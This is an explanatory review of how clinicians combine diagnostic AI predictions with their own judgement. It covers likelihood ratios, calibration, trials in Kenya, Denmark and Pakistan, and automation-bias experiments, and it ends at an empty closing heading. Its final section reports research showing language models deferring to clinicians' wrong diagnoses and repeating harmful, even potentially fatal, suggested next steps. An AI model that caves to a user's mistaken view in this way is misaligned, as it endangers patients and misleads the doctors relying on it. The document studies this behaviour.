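# How clinicians use diagnostic AI and risk predictions in discharge and treatment decisions

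## What a diagnostic prediction is and how it enters a clinical decision

A diagnostic prediction is a computed probability, score or category for one patient. It can concern a disease the patient may already have, such as a blood clot in the lung, or a future event, such as death within 30 days. Doctors have always made such estimates, mostly without numbers. Researchers have tried to compute them since the 1950s, and hospitals now show staff the results in the health record, on the screen where radiologists read scans, or in a chat window. Software that shows clinicians predictions or recommendations during care is called decision support.

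In a survey of 1,007 clinicians reported in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026), 89% had used AI for work in the past year, and 20% had received formal training in it. The 89% includes clinicians who only looked up a drug or had software write a note, so the share who act on predictions about individual patients is probably lower.

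### Kinds of tool

Image and signal readers analyze a medical image or a tracing and return a finding. An electrocardiograph (ECG machine) that prints "atrial fibrillation" above the heart tracing is an old example, and software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram is a recent one.

A risk score is a prediction of a future event, and it can be simple. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use, adds up points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness, and a high total prompts a nurse to call for help. Newer scores use machine learning to combine hundreds of items from the health record, but the clinician sees much the same result on the screen, a single number for each patient.

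Discharge and length-of-stay predictors estimate when a patient will leave hospital. A typical model uses the latest test results and orders to recalculate every morning the probability that the patient will go home within a day. Such models are usually trained on the dates past patients left, which can differ from the dates they were fit to leave.

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text. Given a written case, they can return a ranked list of possible diagnoses, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. This list is also a prediction, but it often has no numbers, which makes it harder to check. These models have spread fast. OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions, grew from 355 active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a study in the journal JAMA described in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical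 intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. About 14% of physicians' queries were about diagnosis and 33% were about treatment and management.

Tools also differ in when clinicians see their output. OpenEvidence responds when a clinician asks a question. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Adam Rodman, a Boston internist who studies these models, described a system that runs passively over the health record and looks for diagnoses that doctors are about to miss. A prediction can also arrive before the doctor has seen the patient, and may then shape the doctor's first impression instead of correcting it.

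### From output to outcome

Several steps lie between a prediction and its effect on a patient's health. The software produces an output, which the clinician reads and which may change what they believe about the patient. That belief informs a decision, such as whether to order a scan, start a drug or send the patient home. Nurses, pharmacists, laboratories and the patient then have to carry out the decision, and the resulting care has to change the outcome.

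An accurate output can fail to help at any of the later steps. In a hypothetical example, a tool correctly flags 80 of 100 patients who have a disease. Doctors already suspected the disease in 60 of them, so the flag adds nothing. Among the other 20, doctors believe the flag in 12 cases and change the plan in 10. Eight patients receive the treatment, and it prevents harm in two of them. The tool has caught 80% of cases but helped two people, and that benefit has to be weighed against all the false alarms among patients without the disease.

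In real data, it is easy to find examples of a model's output being accurate without the clinician's belief becoming equally accurate. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) drew on an earlier trial in which 50 generalist physicians worked through difficult written cases. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored a median of 92% when it worked alone. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by physicians with conventional resources. There were only six cases, so the exact gap between the model and the physicians is unreliable. On five other cases, about management, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone, but both scored low, at 41% and 42%. Physicians without GPT-4 scored 34% on those cases.

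Clinicians can also believe a model's output too readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each worked through 16 dermatological questions with a model's help. The model's answer or its citations were wrong on some questions, which the invitation did not mention. According to the title, the physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model where they should not have.

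### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both are calculated from people whose true condition is already known. A doctor looking at a result doesn't have that knowledge and needs the predictive value, which is the share of patients with that result for whom it is correct. Predictive value depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested.

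Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result turns up in 80% of people with the disease and in 40% of people without it. The ratio of the two is the positive likelihood ratio:

0.80 / (1 − 0.60) = 2

A negative result turns up in 20% of people with the disease and in 60% of people without it, which gives the negative likelihood ratio:

(1 − 0.80) / 0.60 = 1/3

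To apply likelihood ratios, a clinician converts the prior, the probability before the result came in, into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the answer back into a probability. If the prior is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, a positive result raises the odds to 2 to 1 (67%) and a negative result lowers them to 1 to 3 (25%). The negative result is the stronger evidence, an asymmetry that doctors tend to misread.

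If the prior is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A positive result raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%, and a negative result lowers them to 1 to 27, or 3.6%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and the tool flags 80 of them. The tool also flags 360 of the 900 who do not have it. That makes 440 positive results, of which 80, or 18%, are correct.

A more accurate tool changes the estimated probability of disease more. Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, an Arabic-language news article, gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for a system that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist present. These figures correspond to a positive likelihood ratio of about 9.4 and a negative likelihood ratio of about 0.14.

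| Tool | Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 60% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 60% | 10% | 18% | 3.6% |
| Sensitivity 87.2%, specificity 90.7% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Sensitivity 87.2%, specificity 90.7% | 10% | 51% | 1.5% |

Even with the stronger tool, about half of the positive results are false when one patient in ten has the disease. The calculation also depends on an accurate prior, and clinicians disagree about priors. Brodeur and colleagues reused five primary care cases in which 553 practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than repeated answers from language models.

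Many tools compute a probability and show an alert when it exceeds a cut-off that somebody has chosen. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, halving every probability a model produces would leave it unchanged, even though a patient with a 10% risk would then be shown as having a 5% risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, so it would reveal this error. In a calibrated model, about 10% of the patients with a prediction of 10% have the event. A doctor who intends to act on the probability itself needs a calibrated model, and a high AUROC does not guarantee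 calibration.

Acting on the number also requires a decision threshold, the probability at which the better action changes. The threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, and for discharge a short formula can express this trade-off. Suppose a doctor would order a scan for anyone whose risk exceeds 5%. For a patient with a prior of 10%, a negative result from the weaker tool lowers the risk to 3.6%, so the doctor can skip the scan. A positive result doesn't change the decision, because the doctor would have ordered the scan anyway. For a patient with a prior of 50%, no result from either tool in the table would change the decision to scan. A correct prediction can therefore leave a patient's care unchanged even when the doctor believes it and updates correctly.

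### How accurate current systems are

The most reliable figures come from narrow tasks with a clear right answer. Khaberni reports that in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of mammography with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5 per 1,000 with the usual method. Follow-up published in 2026 found sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with about the same specificity. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more frequent in the AI group. The rate of these cancers reflects what patients care about better than the detection rate does, because a programme can raise detection by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

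Language models have a shorter record but have improved quickly. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, tested two models on whether patients in 10,000 emergency department visits needed admission, imaging or antibiotics. GPT-4-turbo was on average 8% less accurate than a resident physician, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo was 24% less accurate. For admission, *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* sums up large evaluations of GPT-4 as showing high sensitivity and low specificity. The model recommended admission for many patients whom emergency physicians would have sent home, and this mistake was more common than recommending a premature discharge.

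The best-known recent result is the emergency department experiment that Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2026. They tested diagnosis at three points in 76 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston: triage on arrival, assessment by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internists received the same text from the record up to that point and listed up to five diagnoses. (Most of the paper's other experiments used an earlier version, o1-preview.) Two other internists graded the lists without knowing their source. At triage, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The figures were 72.4%, 61.8% and 52.6% at the emergency physician's assessment, and 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7% at admission.

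The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and two at admission. Its relative advantage was largest when the least information was available. The blinding seems to have worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The graders agreed only moderately on quality, giving identical scores a little over half the time before they resolved their differences.

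*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of work in progress, reports a test of o1 on cases drawn at random from emergency patients who were later admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. None of these patients went home from the emergency department, so the result doesn't show whether o1 could tell a safe discharge from a dangerous one. The two physicians in the comparison were internists, and emergency doctors might have done better or worse at triage.

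The experiment also compared only lists of diagnoses and did not test what doctors would do with them. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go next, and they call their second-opinion task a proof of concept. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions" for the same reason. Rodman, a senior author of the paper, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the study validates diagnostic performance on real data but does not show that deploying the model makes a difference to care. Many difficult discharges follow long hospital stays, and Rodman conceded in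 KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are more likely to understate than to overstate what current systems can do with a written case. In October 2026, Microsoft published a peer-reviewed study of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, which simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. However, the study was a controlled simulation (*Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*,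 International Business Times UK, 2026), and difficult cases selected for a test do not represent the usual mix of patients at a clinic.

The gap between model and doctor is smaller with ordinary patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had a Google system called AMIE interview 100 patients by text chat before urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care practice. The doctors received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit. Eight weeks later the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in overall quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' management plans as more practical and more cost-effective.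 The study had no control group, and the doctors had the advantage of examining the patients and reading AMIE's list first, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's.

The chart is a weak standard for judging a prediction in one respect, because the doctor who wrote it had seen the prediction. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard in two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians then saw and treated the same patients and judged both versions of the plan blind, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

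The lower ratings for AMIE's management plans fit a wider pattern. Peter Brodeur, first author of both Boston studies, warned in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that a model can rank the right diagnosis first and still propose needless tests that expose the patient to harm. In an NEJM AI study, researchers gave 200 clinical notes to 20 general-purpose language models and priced the resulting plans. The models' plans cost $314 a visit and the physicians' cost $97, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*. Much of the difference came from tests for patients whose physician had ordered none. Some of those tests were worthwhile, since nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed guidelines and caught orders that the physician had left out. But patients whom a doctor sees no reason to test tend to have a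 low prior probability of disease, and when that probability is low, most positive results are false.

### A trial that followed the patients

The clearest test of the whole chain so far is a randomised trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, summer 2026). The tool, AI Consult, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while clinical officers typed their notes, and alerted them when it detected a likely error. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomised 103 officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

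There was reason to expect a benefit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had studied a nearly identical tool in the same clinics. Shroff (2025), in *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*, reports that they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Individual stories also suggested a benefit. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool's prompt she would have missed a child's condition, and the child "would have just gone home". A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

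In the trial, expert reviewers assessed the notes from 2,000 consultations. They were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71) in the notes of officers who had the tool. Some of the difference may be due to better note-writing, since the reviewers could judge only what the officers had recorded.

The AI tool did not measurably improve patient outcomes. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The raw percentages favour the control group, but they also reflect differences between clinics, because the two groups were spread very unevenly across them (one clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group).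 In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

Agweyu and colleagues also recorded what happened between the AI's output and the patient's outcome, and their figures show several points where good advice could fail to improve care. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the advice fully or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Only 17% of patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure in the AI group started treatment, compared with 24% in the control group. Officers classed about half of the patients they assessed for diabetes as at risk, but tested only roughly one in twenty of those.

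The trial may also have missed a real effect. Treatment failed less often than the researchers had expected, the clinics already audited their own quality, and 14 days is a short time to see the benefit of a blood pressure diagnosis. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that endpoints researchers can easily attribute to a model tend to mean little clinically, while endpoints such as death have many other causes. Such endpoints are also rare in primary care. Simulations after the Kenyan trial indicated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths.

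## How clinicians combine a prediction with their own judgement

Clinicians usually already have an opinion about a patient when they read a prediction. The benchmark for combining the two is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. How far clinicians should revise their estimate depends only on the signal's accuracy, whether the signal comes from a paper test strip or a neural network.

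The rule holds only if the likelihood ratio measures what the signal adds to the evidence the clinician has already counted. Suppose a doctor suspects a urinary infection partly because a dipstick turned positive, and software that also uses the dipstick reports that an infection is likely. Some of that output repeats what the doctor already knew, so the doctor should revise their estimate only for the new information. If the software used only the dipstick, the doctor should not revise it at all.

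Two large experiments with doctors measured departures from this benchmark with an equation that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. It works in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log(posterior odds) = d × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly, d and b both equal 1. A value of b below 1 means the person under-weights the prediction, changing their estimate less than its accuracy warrants. Correlation neglect means counting two signals as independent evidence although one already contains the other. It is harder to detect because researchers have to know or estimate how much the signals overlap.

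### The same result from a dipstick and from an AI tool

A general practitioner (GP) who suspects a urinary tract infection has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before getting the laboratory culture result, which takes two to four days. Antibiotics help only if the infection is bacterial, and several other conditions cause similar symptoms. The usual quick test is a urine dipstick that detects signs of white blood cells. *AI Adoption by Human Experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) compared the dipstick with a hypothetical AI tool in an experiment with 372 Danish GPs from about a fifth of the country's practices.

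Each GP read six cases. For each one, they estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe, then did both again after seeing a test result. The researchers chose at random whether the result was positive or negative. They told some GPs that it came from a dipstick and the others that it came from an AI tool, which predicted the culture result from the patient's records and current dipstick. Both groups read that the sensitivity was 80% and the specificity 60%. The study invitation had not mentioned AI.

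A dipstick result moved the GPs' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and an AI result moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. Much of this difference came from GPs who barely changed their estimates. Huang and colleagues counted GPs as non-adopters if their estimate moved by less than three points in at least four of the six cases. 34.1% of the GPs were non-adopters of the AI tool, compared with 6.7% for the dipstick.

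Before the experiment, the GPs put the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, slightly below the figures they then read for both tests, so they were not overrating it. The doctors who discounted the AI tool have a partial defence, because the tool drew on the patient's history, and the case descriptions already listed the patient's age, other illnesses and prescriptions. A doctor who had already taken these into account had some reason to adjust less for the AI result than for a dipstick result, so the 41% may overstate the mistake. This overlap doesn't easily explain how the adopters behaved, though. They gave a positive AI result as much weight as a positive dipstick result, but gave a negative AI result significantly less weight than a negative dipstick result.

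Before asking any multiple-choice questions about the tool, the researchers asked the GPs to write down what they had considered. Adopters tended to mention the tool's accuracy or that it had more data than they did. Non-adopters wrote that they distrusted the tool or couldn't see how it reached its result. "I don't trust AI yet," one GP wrote. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish patients can claim compensation without anyone blaming an individual doctor. National registers showed little difference between adopters and non-adopters in age, sex or quality of prescribing. Non-adopters more often worked in clinics that relied on the telephone and used email and video less.

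With this pair of accuracy figures, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one. The GPs responded accordingly when they thought the result came from a dipstick, with estimated weights of 1.07 for a positive result and 1.12 for a negative one. For the AI tool the weights were 0.87 and 0.55. Applied to a patient with a prior of 50%, these weights give the following probabilities:

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
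|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Average GP, dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Average GP, AI tool | 65% | 35% |

The AI result moved the average GP's estimate about 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a disease out, and Danish doctors learn to apply this rule to white blood cells in urine. They have no such rule for an AI tool, and seeing its sensitivity and specificity on the screen did not make up for the lack of one.

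Alternatively, the GPs may have understood the negative result but discounted it because they feared missing an infection. Huang and colleagues object that this fear would have made GPs respond less to a negative result than to a positive one, whereas they responded about equally to both. That argument is not decisive, because the response to a negative result might otherwise have been larger, and a moderate fear could have reduced it to about the size of the response to a positive one.

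The misreading affected treatment. A doctor who prescribes only above a 30% risk would prescribe at 35% but not at 25%. The GPs were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = 0.037). Their overall prescribing rate after a negative result was also 31% higher with the AI tool, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). After positive results, prescribing did not differ significantly between the two tests.

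The experiment then turned to correlation neglect. The GPs read three more cases, all with weak symptoms, and saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Some of them read that the AI tool had already used the dipstick, in which case the dipstick added nothing. Others read that it had not, which made the dipstick separate evidence. For a patient with a prior of 20%, two positive results should raise the estimate to about 33% if the AI tool has used the dipstick and to 41% if it has not. (This assumes an AI tool as accurate as before and a slightly weaker dipstick, which is what some of the GPs saw.)

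The GPs changed their beliefs by almost the same amount whether the signals overlapped or were independent. After two positive results, they adjusted too much when the signals overlapped and too little when they were independent. Their prescribing followed their beliefs. GPs who had earlier seen a positive AI result alone prescribed almost twice as often when it came with a redundant positive dipstick, although the starting rate was low because the cases were mild. More than three-quarters of the GPs thought it was important to see the dipstick result separately, but fewer than 30% thought they could interpret it better than the AI tool.

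### Radiologists who moved towards the AI and did no better

The Danish GPs saw an invented tool with modest accuracy. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, 2023, last revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used a real algorithm that outperformed most of the doctors in their study. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past Stanford patients. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and computed a probability for each finding from the image alone.

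The radiologists saw each X-ray with or without CheXpert's probabilities, and with or without the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). They gave a probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read the same cases under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York read every case, and their average opinion served as the correct answer. The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

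CheXpert's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of CheXpert and a radiologist would have reached 0.88. Seeing the predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and CheXpert's by 18%. But their answers came no closer to the specialists' verdict on average, and the radiologists took 4% longer. The clinical history, which CheXpert was not given, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the algorithm lacked, which is the usual argument for keeping a doctor involved.

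The average effect was zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. The radiologists improved when CheXpert gave a finding a very low probability, and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure, and got worse where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who followed Bayes' rule with correct beliefs about CheXpert would do at least as well on average with its predictions as without them.

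Agarwal and colleagues compared several versions of the Grether equation to find out what had gone wrong. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave the prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight of 0.87. When a prediction on its own justified multiplying the odds by 10, the radiologists multiplied them by about 1.8. They also treated CheXpert's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

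Under-weighting CheXpert's predictions could not by itself have made the radiologists' decisions worse. A doctor who under-weights a prediction still adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, so if the adjustment changes the decision, a full adjustment would have changed it too. Correlation neglect can do harm because it can move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose CheXpert gives a probability of 30% for a finding that few patients have. That is mildly suspicious compared with the average patient. But if a radiologist has already seen a worrying shadow, CheXpert's prediction already reflects that shadow, and it would usually have been higher if the finding were real. The 30% should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate. When CheXpert's predictions were between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment raised their estimates on average, though according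 to the Bayesian calculation they should have lowered them.

The model also explains why the average effect was zero. In 25% of the assessments, a radiologist with correlation neglect would move their estimate in the right direction and not too far, and CheXpert brought the estimates 11 points closer to the correct answer. In 22%, such a radiologist would move in the wrong direction, and the estimates ended up 4 points further off. In the remaining 54%, there was no firm prediction from the theory, and the estimates worsened by 3 points. Weighted by how often they occurred, these effects cancel almost exactly.

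The result challenges the idea that AI should assist doctors and leave the decision to them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the algorithm, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the algorithm's output should read each X-ray for airspace opacity. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed finding. If a miss cost less than about $100, the algorithm should read almost all the X-rays. If a miss was very costly, a radiologist should read about half of them, mostly without seeing the algorithm's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should read many more cases with the algorithm's help.

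This calculation covers a single finding and measures correctness against the opinion of five specialists, not what later happened to the patients. It supports hiding uncertain predictions from radiologists, but it doesn't show that radiologists can't learn to use them. The participants studied 50 example cases before they started, but the experiment did not test longer training or months of working with the tool. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew that an algorithm had already handled the easy ones.

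### Following a prediction that is wrong

Experiments with deliberate errors find that faulty predictions do considerable damage, which suggests that doctors do not only under-weight predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, showed clinicians a series of predictions, some from models that the researchers had made systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

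Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations, but fell 11.3 points below it when the predictions were biased. At those rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if the tool were biased in somewhat more than a quarter of cases.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, showing which part of the X-ray the model had relied on. Regulators had recommended explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that doctors would notice a model's bad reasoning if they could see it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the biased models' explanations pointed to features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Seeing the explanations did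 not restore the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models. Automation bias is following a prediction despite other available evidence that it is wrong, and in this study some of that evidence appeared on the same screen as the prediction.

Explanations seem to add little to correct predictions either. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a map of the image regions behind the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

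### Doctors with advice from a language model

A language model produces written reasons, which give a doctor more to check than a score or a highlighted patch. An early trial suggested that doctors made poor use of them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported that access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to diagnostic scores in a trial of 50 physicians. Brodeur and colleagues later drew on this experiment.

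Later trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as a second opinion, summarises two of them. In Goh and colleagues' second trial, on treatment and management, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than doctors without it. In 2026, Everett and colleagues compared two workflows, one in which the AI gives the first opinion and one in which it gives the second. Doctors did better with either workflow than with conventional resources, but adding a doctor to the AI did not reliably improve on the AI alone. *AI Consilium* also cites a review in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several diagnostic measures, but the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

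AI advice can improve physicians' accuracy on average while leading them to change some correct answers to wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered dermatological questions, then saw the answer and sources from a system called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at each question a second time.

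The physicians also rated whether CORA's sources supported its answer, and they followed the answer more often when they thought a source supported it, both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it and in 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's and in 23 of 25 if they did not. These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder in other ways.

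To measure how much harm faulty advice does, researchers have to assign it at random. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise language models, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

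Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and in 76.1% with partly faulty advice. The second group received faulty advice on only half of its cases, so if its scores on the other cases did not suffer, it lost about 28 points on each faulty case. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether those given faulty advice did worse than they would have without AI.

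The 20 hours of training did not prevent the loss. A warning attached to each case may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians had access to recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on three other language models' judgements. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested the two cues together, it is unclear which one helped. The confidence interval also includes very small benefits.

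### When the clinician steers the model

In all of these trials, the model advised the doctor. In a chat, the doctor also describes the case and often mentions a suspected diagnosis, which can change the model's answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this effect using 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first received only the case, then the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

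On average, the models named the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when an expert's list included it and 5.4 points less often when the list omitted it. Part of the gain came from repeating the answer in the list. The loss varied widely between models, with GPT-4o losing 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

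The misleading lists also contained plausible but harmful next steps, which expert clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps graded potentially fatal at least once in its 20 runs per case, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. OpenAI and Google both had newer models by October 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to current products, but the gap suggests that hospitals need to test how often each model they use repeats harmful suggestions.

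A model that is less likely to adopt a clinician's wrong diagnosis may also be less likely to adopt a correct one. GPT-4o changed its wrong answer every time a clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, but it also changed a correct answer in 97% of cases when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning changed a correct answer in about 6% or 7% of cases, but they accepted a valid correction in little more than a quarter of the cases where the clinician offered one.

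Two simple precautions helped. When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in their own reasoning, three models regained most or all of the accuracy they had lost because of the misleading list, but GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous suggestions. The other precaution was to run a case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this method, the models repeated an average of 5% of the potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32%, and kept 73% of the helpful ones.

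Lopez and colleagues also recommend that doctors ask an easily swayed model for its diagnoses before telling it their own. This keeps the model's answer independent, but the doctor sees it early and may anchor on it. The order matters because of correlation neglect. A doctor who types "probably pneumonia" and gets pneumonia back may take the answer as a second opinion when it partly repeats the doctor's own suggestion. The experiment did not test whether doctors make this mistake, because it simulated the clinicians' side of the conversation. But the GPs who counted one dipstick twice did so despite an explicit warning that the signals overlapped, and doctors using a chat window get no such warning.

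### Why doctors both ignore and over-trust AI

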